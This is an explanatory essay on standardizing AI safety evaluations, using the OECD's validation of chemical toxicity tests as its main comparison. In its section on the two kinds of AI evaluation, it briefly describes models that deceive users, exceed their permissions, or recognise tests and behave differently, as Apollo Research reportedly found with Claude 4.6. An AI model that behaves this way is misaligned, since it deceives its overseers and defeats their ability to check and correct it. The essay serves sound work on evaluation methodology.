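# Standardizing AI safety evaluations before their measurement validity is established

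## What does it mean for a safety test to be standardized, and to be valid?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or how the model tends to behave when it has the chance to. AI companies and government institutes evaluate models before release, and lawmakers have started to require it. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, described the European Union as the first jurisdiction to make evaluations compulsory for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that present "systemic risk". Standardizing a test means settling how everyone must carry it out, so that results from different places are comparable. The test's validity, meaning whether it measures the danger in question, is a separate matter that researchers still dispute for many AI evaluations.

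Toxicologists have dealt with the same problem for decades. Members of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly industrialised countries, accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratories followed the OECD's quality rules and its official procedures, known as test guidelines. This 1981 rule is called Mutual Acceptance of Data. Some of the test guidelines were checked for years before they became official, while others were adopted because they had long been in use. Their history shows what can happen when a test becomes official before anyone has established what it measures, and most of the toxicologists' vocabulary also applies to AI.

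### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, while a risk is the chance and size of harm under actual conditions of use. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, an arm of the World Health Organization (WHO), puts processed meat and tobacco in the same top group because there is convincing evidence that each can cause cancer in people. The grouping does not measure how likely cancer is at a particular level of exposure, according to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026). Smoking is far more dangerous than eating bacon, as Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* points out.

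AI researchers use the words in much the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A model that can write working attack software is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on who can use the model, which safeguards are in place and how well the likely targets have defended themselves. A test of the model alone gives the same result whether ten people or ten million can use the model.

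### What a regulator can fix

"Standardizing a test" can mean fixing any of several things, one of which is the procedure for running it. In chemistry, the procedure covers the equipment, the preparations and the data analysis. For an AI model, it would cover the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and the elicitation, which is the effort to get the model to perform as well as it can.

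A regulator can also fix the threshold, the result that triggers action. AI companies have set their own thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks, and the ones that Bengio and colleagues compared vary a good deal. OpenAI defined its "High" level in words, as a capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and required security controls and safeguards for a model that reached it. Magic, a smaller developer, set numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The frameworks mostly lacked explicit numerical limits on risk itself, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

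A standard can also cover the report, meaning what the developer must disclose. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements on safety frameworks and incidents. For evaluations in particular, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, recommends documenting the system version, the test environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a risk.

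These choices are largely independent. A regulator who sets a threshold but leaves the procedure open encourages each company to pick a test that its model passes. Standardizing only the report lets outsiders see how weak a test is without obliging anyone to keep using it.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a test gives the same result when repeated, in one laboratory or across several. Researchers usually check reliability across laboratories with a ring trial, in which several laboratories run the same protocol on the same samples, typically without knowing what the samples are. Validity is the extent to which a test result supports the claim drawn from it. Toxicologists instead use the term relevance, which the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) describes as the extent to which a method correctly measures or predicts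 the biological effect of interest. Validating a test means showing that it is reliable and relevant for a stated purpose.

The stated purpose matters because the same test can be valid for one claim and useless for another. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores high on arithmetic. The score is good evidence that the model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. Testers can check sums directly, but intelligence is an abstract quality, or construct, that they can measure only through a stand-in. A test has construct validity if the stand-in measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed this idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as personality.

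Much of AI testing has this difficulty. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

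External validity is whether a result found under test conditions holds outside them. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's test of how readily its Llama 3 model complied with requests for harmful content. Anyone can download Llama 3 and train it further, and a little of this training cheaply removes the safeguards. The result could therefore be accurate for the model as Meta released it and still be a poor guide to what people could do with it.

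A reliable test can measure the wrong thing. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model can calculate with numbers of any size, and uses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Ten laboratories run the questions with the same settings and get the same high score, so the test is repeatable. But the competition's writers chose numbers that a student can handle on paper. Bean and colleagues note that success on those would not predict performance on larger numbers, where the language models of the time struggled. Repeating the test in more laboratories would not reveal this fault, because they would get the same score. The examiner needs something from outside the test, such as a set of long multiplications with known answers. These known answers are reference results, which everyone agrees to take as correct when judging a new test.

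### Counting a test's errors

A test's errors are easy to count when reference results exist. Suppose a laboratory runs a new test on 100 substances, and earlier work that everyone trusts has established that 20 are harmful and 80 are not.

| Test result | Really harmful | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| "Safe" | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful substances that the test catches, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless substances that it clears, here 64 out of 80, or 80%. A regulator about to approve a substance will care more about the share of "safe" results that are wrong, here 2 out of 66, or 3%. That figure is easy to confuse with the share of harmful substances that the test misses, which is 2 out of 20, or 10%.

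The share of "safe" results that are wrong depends on the mix of substances tested as well as on the test. *Describing the validity of carcinogen screening tests* (Cooper, Saracci and Cole, 1979) gives figures for a widely used screen that correctly classified 157 of 175 carcinogens and 94 of 108 non-carcinogens. Its sensitivity was 90%, the same as that of the invented test, and its specificity was higher, at 87%. Yet 18 of its 112 negative results (16%) were wrong, because 62% of the substances tested were carcinogens, compared with 20% in the invented case.

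Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. If the laboratory requires a stronger signal before it calls a substance harmful, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful substances. Both figures can differ between classes of chemicals too, so a test that performs well on one class may not perform well on another. In toxicology, a test's applicability domain is the range of substances for which it has been shown to work.

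The laboratory cannot calculate any of these percentages without the reference results. Suppose nobody knows which 20 substances are harmful. The laboratory still has its 34 "harmful" and 66 "safe" results, and it can repeat the run until it is certain of them. But those results would be the same whether all 20 harmful substances were among the 34 or all 20 were among the 66. In the first case, sensitivity is 100% and every "safe" result is right. In the second, sensitivity is zero and 30% of the "safe" results are wrong.

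The reference results have to be good, and agreeing on them can be hard. Cooper and colleagues remark that measures of validity are meaningful only relative to the criteria chosen for "carcinogen", which might be cancer in animals or in people. Human data are the best reference for effects on human health, but the OECD notes that good human data are hard to obtain and are lacking for chemicals that do not cause the effect. Without substances known to be harmless, researchers cannot work out how often a test gives a false alarm.

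### The two kinds of AI evaluation

The usual division of AI safety tests into dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Paskov and colleagues describe capability as how a model could behave in the real world and alignment as how it would behave.

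A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Some use exam-style questions, some set the model a practical task, and others are uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. These evaluations mainly assess hazard. If a model completes a task, it can do that task, though how closely the task resembles the real danger is open to dispute. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. Singapore AISI states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

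An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it deceives its users or exceeds its permissions. This bears on the other half of risk, how likely a model is to use a capability harmfully. Construct validity is a particular worry here because different tendencies can produce the same behaviour. A model may give a false answer as part of a strategy, or only because it tends to agree with the user (sycophancy). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a scoring guide for such studies, and one of its criteria is whether a test can distinguish strategic deception from sycophancy. Unlike chemical samples, some models can also recognise that they are, or may be, being tested (evaluation awareness), and may behave differently as a result. Singapore AISI reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research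 found so much evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

### Why the order of events matters

The OECD now asks that a new chemical test be validated before it becomes official. A test can also become official before it is validated. Regulators then make decisions based on its results, and if the validation goes badly, they have to choose which of those decisions to reopen.

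Some tests become official without ever being validated. The OECD acknowledged in 2005 that regulators accept many long-used toxicity tests without formal validation by present-day criteria, and that its own test guidelines rest largely on such methods. It also held that these tests had produced relevant information and still did, and long experience with a test is some evidence that it works. But some of the methods accepted on their history of use have since become the standard for judging newer ones, so an undetected error in an old test also distorts the assessment of its successors.

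Suppose regulators made the invented test official without validating it and later adopted its results as the reference. Someone then develops a perfect test, which flags the 20 harmful substances and clears the 80 harmless ones. The official record lists 34 substances as harmful, and the perfect test flags only 18 of them. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 53%, so it seems to miss almost half of all harmful substances. The 16 it seems to miss are harmless substances that the old test wrongly flagged. The two harmful substances that the old test missed are recorded as the new test's false alarms.

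## How do chemical regulators validate a test before making it official?

An error in an official chemical test spreads widely because governments are legally bound to accept the results under the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), an arrangement that some non-member countries have joined. Governments also cannot ask a company to use a different method where an agreed guideline exists, as Kovatch (2024), the US national coordinator for the Test Guidelines Programme, explains in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34*.

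The obligation covers only the data. Each government still chooses which tests to require, how to interpret the results and what to do about the chemical. Two countries can accept the same study of a pesticide, and one can ban the product while the other licenses it. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the arrangement saves governments and industry more than 309 million euros a year, mainly because companies need not repeat tests for each market. When the coordinators add a guideline to the more than 160 that now exist, they commit their countries to accepting data from laboratories that their own inspectors may never visit, so they want to know beforehand that the method works when people other than its developers use it.

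### Guidance Document 34

The OECD's advice on validation is in Guidance Document 34, published in August 2005. It grew out of a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden, where experts agreed on principles for validating new tests. The OECD began expanding these into practical guidance in 1998 and sent a draft to member countries in late 2001. A conference in Stockholm in 2002 produced 40 recommendations for improving the draft, and experts met in Maryland in October 2004 to address the remaining disputes.

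The Solna principles require a developer to state why regulators need the test and how what it measures relates to the harm of concern. The protocol must be public and detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the test to follow. The developer must show that results are repeatable within and between laboratories, try the test on reference chemicals, and compare the results with what toxicologists already know about those chemicals. All supporting data must be open to review.

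In 2005 the OECD did not require even new methods to go through validation studies and peer review before becoming test guidelines, though it discouraged regulators from accepting unvalidated tests and asked them to justify in writing any they accepted.

Guidance Document 34 also describes a "modular approach", which Hartung and colleagues at the European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods proposed in 2004. They divided the evidence for a test into seven modules: its definition, repeatability within one laboratory, transfer to other laboratories, reproducibility between laboratories, predictive capacity, applicability domain, and performance standards for judging similar tests later. A developer can complete the modules in any order and use old data where they are good enough. Researchers can also study reproducibility and predictive capacity separately. For example, three or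 four laboratories might test a short list of chemicals to see whether their results agree, while one laboratory tests the longer list needed to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

### From one laboratory to several

The developer first defines what the test measures, what regulators would use it for and how to draw a conclusion from a reading. This can expose a gap between the measurement and the harm before anyone pays for a trial. For example, some tests detect whether a chemical binds to the oestrogen receptor, the protein through which oestrogen acts on a cell. The OECD notes that these tests cannot distinguish a chemical that activates the receptor from one that blocks it. They can help regulators choose chemicals for further study, but they cannot establish what a chemical does in the body.

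Next, the developer's laboratory repeats the test to see whether it gets the same answer each time. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* (Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for chemicals that act on the receptor for male hormones. The results varied too much even in the lead laboratory, because a second hormone receptor in the cells interfered. The developers built a new cell line without the second receptor, and that version passed validation.

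*Setting off on the right path* (2025), an article of advice for researchers, notes that validation starts after many scientists would consider their method finished. Part of the remaining work is transferring the method to a second laboratory, which lacks the developers' unwritten knowledge and has only the protocol and whatever training it receives. *Validation of the Electrophilic Allergen Screening Assay* (2026) describes how four US laboratories prepared to try a new test for skin allergens. Staff from three of them trained with the developers in person. Each laboratory then ran ten plates containing only controls (a substance that should react and a plain solvent that should not) to learn what normal results looked like before it received any real samples.

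Even experienced laboratories can run into trouble at this stage. In one study of how chemicals poison cells, a laboratory that already knew the technique got different results from both the lead laboratory and a newcomer. Jacobs and colleagues report that the cause emerged in a face-to-face review: the experienced laboratory had adapted the protocol and was adding a growth-enhancing treatment to its plates, which made the cells less sensitive.

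A test for harm to embryos depends on clumps of stem cells floating in a plastic dish. In too many dishes the clumps stuck to the plastic, even though the laboratories had used the right supplier and order number. The clumps probably stuck because the manufacturer sterilised dishes for the American market differently. The laboratories could not show that they were proficient in the test, and by 2024 it had still not progressed at the European validation centre.

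### The ring trial

The coordinator of a ring trial normally sends out the chemicals under code, because a technician who knows that a sample is a well-known allergen may be tempted to read a borderline result as positive or to repeat a run that came out negative. Coding also makes it harder to handle the chemicals safely, so the OECD suggests giving laboratories a sealed envelope of hazard information for each chemical, to open only in an emergency. At the end of the trial, each laboratory returns all its envelopes and explains in writing why it opened any of them.

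Nobody may adjust the protocol once the coded phase of a ring trial has begun, so a fault discovered then can be expensive. US agencies had this problem with a test that used MCF-7 cells, which are breast cancer cells that multiply in response to oestrogen. According to Harrill (2025), in *International harmonization of test method validation*, the study ran from 2004 to 2011 and cost more than $4 million before the agencies ended it because laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. A validation study usually costs $300,000 to $500,000. Jacobs and colleagues put the agreement between laboratories at 14 out of 26 (54%) and mention poor performance on chemicals that block the hormone. Harrill, a toxicologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, attributes the failure to a relatively minor difference in procedure.

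Other tests have done badly in a trial and still moved forward. Toxicologists use the comet assay to look for DNA damage in the cells of treated animals. In an early round, two laboratories got a negative result even for the positive control, a substance known to cause the damage, and five laboratories disagreed about which chemicals were harmful. The organisers revised the protocol and went on to a full validation, but ran into a new problem with a chemical that becomes harmful only after the body has processed it. They then asked experts to review other data on that chemical.

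A trial's outcome also depends on which chemicals the organisers choose. Most disagreements between laboratories involve substances near the threshold between "harmful" and "safe", rather than clear cases such as strong allergens or water. A set with few borderline substances therefore makes a test look more reproducible than it will be in use.

### Whether the result predicts harm

Researchers express a test's predictive capacity as its sensitivity and specificity. *Validation of the Epi2SensA Method Using the EpiDerm™ Model* (2026) reports both figures, and the agreement between laboratories, for a skin allergy test that uses laboratory-grown human skin. Because the test closely resembled one that had already passed validation, the researchers had fixed targets to meet.

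| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between four laboratories on 20 chemicals | 85% | at least 80% |
| Average agreement within each laboratory | 83.3% | at least 80% |
| Sensitivity | 88.1% | at least 85% |
| Specificity | 88.9% | at least 65% |

The targets reflect a judgement that missing a harmful chemical is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one. A test can wrongly flag a third of harmless chemicals and still meet the targets, but it fails if it misses a fifth of harmful ones.

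The OECD advises organisers to use few, if any, chemicals whose hazard is obvious without a biological test, such as strong acids in a trial of a skin corrosion test. Identifying those correctly is weak evidence that the test works. The chemicals should also resemble the ones that regulators will later use the test on, since the choice determines the applicability domain that the trial can support, meaning the range of chemicals for which the test can be relied on.

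When good reference results do not exist, the OECD accepts that a rigorous assessment of predictive capacity may be impossible. It recommends assessing relevance from the available evidence and reviewing the test's status periodically. Jacobs and colleagues add that researchers validated some of the first cell tests for hormone disruption only for reliability, without at first trying to predict harm in a living animal. They expect this to become more common and want regulators to understand the difference. A regulator who hears only that such a test is "validated" could easily assume it has been shown to predict harm in animals.

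### Peer review and adoption

A panel of independent scientists then examines the whole file, including the data from failed studies. Its members should have had no part in developing or validating the test and should not stand to gain from the outcome. They can find faults that a ring trial misses, such as unsuitable reference chemicals or conclusions that go beyond the data. They need not agree on everything, but their report should describe any dissent. Under Guidance Document 34, the sponsor of the validation study, which can be a commercial company, decides whether to approve the panel's recommendations and whether the test counts as validated.

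The national coordinators provide a further check because they adopt each guideline by consensus, so one country's unresolved objection can hold it up. Before adoption, an expert group drafts the text and the countries comment on it in up to three rounds. Kovatch's approximate durations for the stages between proposal and approval add up to between three and eight years.

The laboratory work can take up a small part of that time. Jacobs and colleagues cite three quick validations:

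- The kDPRA, which measures how fast a chemical reacts with fragments of protein as a sign that it may cause skin allergy, took three years in all, including the ring trial and formal adoption.
- KeratinoSens, which uses human skin cells for the same purpose, had a ring trial of less than a year, from mid-2009 to early 2010. The OECD adopted it in 2015.
- An assay that uses fish gill cells in place of live fish needed less than two years of experiments, in 2015 and 2016. The OECD adopted it in 2021.

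For the second and third tests, about five years passed between the end of the experiments and adoption. In other cases, the delay comes at the start, when developers send out a method before they have finished optimising it. Harrill reports that participants in validation studies also blame delays on the loss of key staff, unreliable funding and the difficulty of shipping samples across borders.

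Regulators may not rely on a test's results even if the test has an official guideline. Čavoški, Holden and Lee (2026), in *Critical appraisal of the european commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing*, note that people often confuse validating a test with developing an OECD guideline. They also write that regulatory culture in the EU still favors animal studies, partly because some regulators are unfamiliar with the alternatives.

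### Could regulators skip the ring trial?

Some people who want faster adoption have proposed dropping ring trials across several laboratories. They have a serious reason to hurry, since most of the new methods would replace animal tests. Čavoški and colleagues cite figures showing that regulatory testing in the EU used over 15 million animals between 2015 and 2023, almost 40% of them for chemical safety. In June 2026 the European Commission published a roadmap for phasing out such tests. People responsible for the guidance have also questioned the need for ring trials. *The future of validation* (Barroso, 2023), a presentation from the Commission's research centre, includes a slide headed "Need for multi-laboratory ring trials?", and Kovatch's list of priorities for revision includes whether a trial with three or more laboratories and a large set of chemicals is always necessary.

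Jacobs and colleagues reply that ring trials are indispensable and are not the main cause of delay. The timelines above support their claim about delay, although they chose the examples themselves. To show that the trials are needed, they list 11 methods that ran into trouble during validation, including the ones with the wrong dishes and the unreported growth treatment. The list shows that other laboratories find faults that the developer's own laboratory misses, but not how often, because it leaves out the methods that passed without incident.

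It also supports large trials less strongly than small ones. Six of the 11 methods had problems during transfer, which can involve as few as two laboratories. But two laboratories may not be enough. When the experienced laboratory in the cell-poisoning study disagreed with the lead laboratory, either could have been at fault, and the newcomer's result pointed to the experienced one. The problem with the dishes might never have been found if all the participants had bought their supplies in the same country.

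Jacobs and colleagues would rather make the trials more efficient. Many past trials recorded only whether each laboratory called a chemical positive or negative. Those results carry little information, so some trials needed as many as 24 chemicals per laboratory. The fish gill trial compared the concentration at which each chemical halved the cells' viability, and needed only six chemicals in five laboratories. If regulators later change the threshold, researchers can also use the numerical results to reclassify the chemicals without repeating the trial.

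Another option is to match the level of proof to the use. *The rise of new approach methodologies (NAMs) for environmental safety assessment* (2026), a systematic review, argues that regulators could use a method to decide which chemicals to examine first even without a full ring trial, but would need a more robust trial or full validation before using it to classify chemicals or assess risk. Guidance Document 34 already has some of this flexibility, since it allows a method to go straight from preliminary studies to independent assessment if the early results, existing data and knowledge of how the test works are strong enough.

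### The revision of Guidance Document 34

The OECD added a revision of Guidance Document 34 to its work plan in April 2023. The 2005 text predates many of today's cell-based and computer methods, and it gives no guidance on "defined approaches", which combine several results by a fixed rule. Experts from the United States, the Netherlands and the European Commission's research centre are leading the revision. The 2005 version remains in effect until they finish, which they expect to do in 2027, according to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), in the congress programme of ESTIV, a European society for laboratory toxicology.

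The main new element is a set of "readiness criteria", a checklist for deciding whether a method deserves an expensive trial. Harrill presented the state of the drafts in September 2025. The developer would have to show what regulatory need the method meets, identify the steps where small deviations change the result, and report how well the laboratory reproduces its own findings. Later items cover the method's transfer to at least one other laboratory, any protocol changes that followed, and an independent audit of the data. Programmes would not have to turn the answers into a score.

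Harrill used the MCF-7 study to argue for such a checklist. A developer who had tested how much each step could vary might have found the step that caused trouble before the agencies spent $4 million. But that depends on someone thinking to vary the right step, and the workflow Harrill presented still includes a trial in at least two laboratories. The experts have drafted separate criteria for computer models, whose developers would have to document the algorithm, training data and software version, give reviewers access to the model, and assess the risk of wrong predictions.

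## What happened when unvalidated animal tests became the yardstick?

Most animal tests are long-used methods that regulators accepted without formal validation, according to *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026). The Draize test for eye damage and the two-year rodent test for cancer are the best-studied cases of such a method becoming the standard for judging its replacements.

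### How the two tests became official

John Draize and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described their method in 1944. A technician pulls out a rabbit's lower eyelid, puts 0.1 millilitres of the substance into the pouch and holds the lids together for at least a second. The other eye serves as the control. Over the next three days, observers score clouding of the cornea from 0 to 4 and use similar scales for the iris and for redness and swelling of the surrounding membrane. They may keep checking for three weeks to see whether the damage heals.

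The FDA adopted the Draize test in 1961. Prinsen, Hendriksen and colleagues (2017) note in *The Isolated Chicken Eye test to replace the Draize test in rabbits* that toxicologists already considered its subjective scoring a serious problem. The FDA responded in 1964 with an illustrated guide for observers. The OECD published its own guideline in 1981, which the European Community adopted in 1984. Later revisions reduced the number of rabbits and their suffering but left the exposure procedure mostly unchanged.

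In the cancer test, laboratories dose rats and mice for about two years and then look for tumours. Gold, Slone and Ames explain that the US national testing programmes used the highest dose the animals could tolerate, and half that dose, to get the best chance of a positive result from a small number of animals. The design was not meant to estimate the risk to people at low doses, but regulators used it for that by extrapolating in a straight line from the high doses to human exposure.

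The extrapolation gives a "virtually safe dose", at which the estimated risk is one cancer in a million. Gold, Slone and Ames report that dividing the highest tolerated dose by 740,000 comes within a factor of ten of the virtually safe dose for 96% of the carcinogens. Researchers choose the highest tolerated dose before the two-year study starts, so the tumours they count at the end have little effect on the virtually safe dose.

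### What happened when laboratories repeated the tests

Toxicologists had evidence that the Draize test was unreliable ten years before the OECD made the test official. In 1971 Weil and Scala published a comparison of eye and skin irritation results from different laboratories. According to Karmaus and colleagues, the eye test comparison covered nine materials and 24 laboratories, and the standard deviation between laboratories was 42% to 59% of the average score. If a material scored 40 on average, a typical laboratory's score would be 17 to 24 points away from that.

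Some toxicologists dismissed such findings because the studies predated the OECD's guideline and its laboratory quality rules. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, re-examined the question using safety files that companies had submitted to the European Chemicals Agency. They found 491 substances with at least two Draize results that their software could assign to a standard category, and calculated how likely each result was to recur when someone tested the substance again, possibly in another laboratory.

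| One result | Chance of the same result in another test | Chance of "non-irritant" in another test |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: serious or irreversible damage | 73% | 10% |
| Moderate: heals within 21 days | 33% | 59% |
| Mild: heals within 7 days | 16% | 80% |
| Non-irritant | 94% | 94% |

The test is fairly consistent for severe irritants but poor for substances between severe and harmless. Even the 94% repeat rate for non-irritants is less impressive than it looks, because about three-quarters of the substances in the wider dataset were non-irritants. If results were assigned at random at that rate, a substance classified as a non-irritant once would be classified that way again about 75% of the time.

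The data are imperfect, because about a fifth of the 9,782 Draize records took their result from a similar substance, and many of the real tests dated from the 1980s or earlier. Figures from another collection differ. *Cosmetics Europe compilation of historical serious eye damage/eye irritation in vivo data* (Barroso, Pfannenbecker and colleagues, 2016) brings together old Draize results to help developers choose chemicals for trials of new tests. In that collection, severe results recurred 62.5% of the time, and moderate and mild results, merged into one category, 71% of the time.

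Adriaens, Barroso and colleagues (2014) reported much higher corresponding figures, 93% and 88%, in *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation*. Karmaus and colleagues mark these as modelled values. The 2014 team had the raw data and could assess variation within a study, but that leaves out differences between laboratories. The rabbit skin test is also unreliable in its middle categories. In *Analysis of variability in the rabbit skin irritation assay*, Rooney, Choksi and colleagues (2021) found that mild and moderate irritants each had less than a 50% chance of the same result on retesting.

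Researchers disagree more sharply about the cancer test. Gottmann, Kramer and colleagues (2001), in *Data Quality in Predictive Toxicology*, compared 121 pairs of results, each with one result from the US national programmes and one from the general scientific literature. In 57% of the pairs, the two results agreed on whether the chemical caused cancer, compared with the roughly 50% expected from tossing coins.

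There is also substantial evidence on the other side. Gold, Wright and colleagues (1987), in *Reproducibility of results in "near-replicate" carcinogenesis bioassays*, compared only experiments that gave the same chemical by the same route to the same sex and strain of animal. The published verdicts agreed in 61 of 70 comparisons. The disagreements mostly involved weakly active chemicals or, in mice, shorter experiments. In the later update by Gold, Slone and Ames, 139 of 166 comparisons agreed, or 84%.

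Part of the gap comes from the choice of experiments, since closely matched studies should agree more often. This cannot explain all of it, because Gottmann and colleagues found little improvement in agreement when they accounted for species, sex, strain and affected organ. The lower figure may still be more relevant for judging a replacement if the reference results come from a mixture of old studies.

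### How an imperfect reference hides a good test

If a reference test gives the right yes-or-no answer 85% of the time, a perfect new test will agree with it only 85% of the time.

Now suppose the new test is also right 85% of the time and its errors are independent of the reference's. The two agree 74.5% of the time, because both are right 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and both are wrong 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). More generally, if the reference is right with probability *r* and the new test with probability *n*, they agree with probability *rn* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *n*).

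| How often the new test is right | How often it agrees with the reference |
|---|---|
| 85% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 95% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 85% |

A regulator who requires 80% agreement with the reference would reject the test that is right 90% of the time, even though that test is more accurate than the reference.

The regulator might also accept a worse test, because errors are not always independent. If a new test is right 85% of the time and half of its errors fall on the same chemicals as the reference's errors, it agrees with the reference 85% of the time, the same as the perfect test. A test with all the same errors as the reference would score 100%. Developers who want approval therefore have a reason to imitate the old test's faults.

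The same formula gives a rough estimate of the cancer test's accuracy, if a chemical's true effect on rodents is taken as the right answer. Two runs of one test agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)², where *r* is the chance that a single run is right. Gottmann and colleagues' 57% implies that a single run is right about 69% of the time, while the 84% from matched experiments implies about 91%. Even a perfect predictor of rodent cancer would be expected to match single test results only that often. The estimate assumes that errors are independent and equally common in both directions. It also misses errors that every laboratory repeats, such as tumours that appear only because the dose was nearly toxic.

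Real data show a similar pattern. In *Modelling the Tox21 10 K chemical profiles for in vivo toxicity prediction*, computer models used cell-test results to predict many kinds of harm in animals, and they scored better on the kinds for which repeated animal tests agreed more closely (a correlation of 0.61). Noisy animal data can lower a model's score in two ways, because researchers use the data both to build the model and to grade it.

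### The eye tests that had to match the rabbit

Developers of new eye tests ran into this problem in the 1990s. The European Commission and the British Home Office organised a trial in which 37 laboratories tried nine possible replacements for the rabbit test on 60 coded chemicals. Laboratories running the same test got similar results, but the correlations with the rabbits' Draize scores were typically below 0.6, and the organisers could not recommend any of them as a full replacement. *Eye Irritation Testing*, which Balls, Berg and colleagues wrote after a 1998 workshop, reviews several such trials, including this one.

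They also cite computer simulations of how closely a perfectly repeatable new test could have matched the rabbit scores. Variation in those scores alone would have limited the correlation to between 0.89 and 0.95 over the full range of irritancy, and to between 0.65 and 0.80 for the milder substances typical of cosmetics. Random variation in the rabbit scores therefore explains much of the new tests' poor performance on cosmetics, but it cannot by itself explain correlations below 0.6 on a set of chemicals that ran from harmless to severe. Balls and colleagues suggest further causes, including the choice of chemicals, the statistics and the new tests themselves.

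Some of the disagreement came from features of the rabbit test that have little to do with human eyes. Technicians packed powders into the eyelid pouch, where they could stay for up to 24 hours and scratch the eye as well as poison it. Sodium perborate, a bleaching agent, caused severe and lasting damage this way, but several of the laboratory tests gave it low scores. Balls and colleagues point out that nobody is exposed like this in an accident. Rabbits also have a third eyelid, which quickly wipes away some oily substances. An early test on isolated rabbit eyes rated four such substances as irritants, although they had not irritated the eyes of live rabbits. All four turned out to irritate skin.

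The yardstick could also change during a study. While German researchers were working on two tests for severe irritants, from 1988 to 1994, the EU widened its definition of "severe" to include any damage that had not healed within 21 days. Their rules for interpreting the new tests no longer predicted the official category well enough, so the researchers had to derive new ones from data they had already collected.

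Prinsen and colleagues began working with isolated eyes in the early 1980s and needed a supply from slaughterhouses. They expected pig eyes to be the most suitable because they resemble human eyes. They chose chicken eyes instead, partly because their instrument could not measure the full swelling of the thicker pig cornea, and partly because regulators would accept the test only if its results matched those from rabbits, whose corneas are about as thick as a chicken's. The OECD later accepted the chicken test as a partial replacement for the Draize test.

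### Skin allergy and Test Guideline 497

Toxicologists working on skin allergy partly avoided this problem by comparing the results of new tests with data from people as well as animals. In 2021 the OECD adopted Test Guideline 497, which covers defined approaches, or fixed rules for combining test results. The simplest uses three non-animal tests, one for each of three steps towards an allergy: the chemical binds to protein, skin cells react, and immune cells become active. The final classification is the one that at least two of the tests agree on.

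A majority vote among the three tests can cancel out some errors. If each test were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time. Real tests make some of the same errors, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

The experts judged these approaches against two sets of reference results. One came from the standard mouse test, and the experts checked the underlying studies before accepting a chemical's classification. The other came from people, mainly from old patch tests on volunteers. If a new approach and the mouse test give different results for a chemical, the human result can help show which is wrong.

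How researchers curate the animal data affects the yardstick. Karmaus and colleagues compare two analyses of the mouse test. A negative result recurred 52% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. The first included any chemical with at least two studies and weighted each study equally, while the second required three studies and treated the majority result as the answer. The two analyses also sorted allergens into different numbers of categories.

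In 2025 the OECD extended the guideline to let laboratories use other official cell and chemical tests as inputs, according to *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates*, which Slankster-Schmierer (2025) wrote for ICAPO, a group that promotes non-animal methods at the OECD. A further update added a statistical model for estimating the dose from which a safety assessment can start, according to her *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates*.

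Few other hazards offer the same opportunity. Researchers cannot ethically put suspected corrosives into volunteers' eyes or give people suspected carcinogens, and AI evaluators have hardly any agreed reference results for the most serious harms.

### The defence of the animal tests

Karmaus and colleagues caution against equating variability with a lack of validity, since living things vary. Regulators also allow for error when they derive a safe dose for people from an animal study. They divide by uncertainty factors, and a large enough factor can cover much of the disagreement between studies. Karmaus and colleagues cite a comparison based on medicines whose toxic doses in people are known. Dividing the doses from rodent studies by at least 100 gave a dose low enough to protect people for 95% of the medicines. Doses derived from human cells and similar methods needed a factor of only 10,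 because they were lower to begin with.

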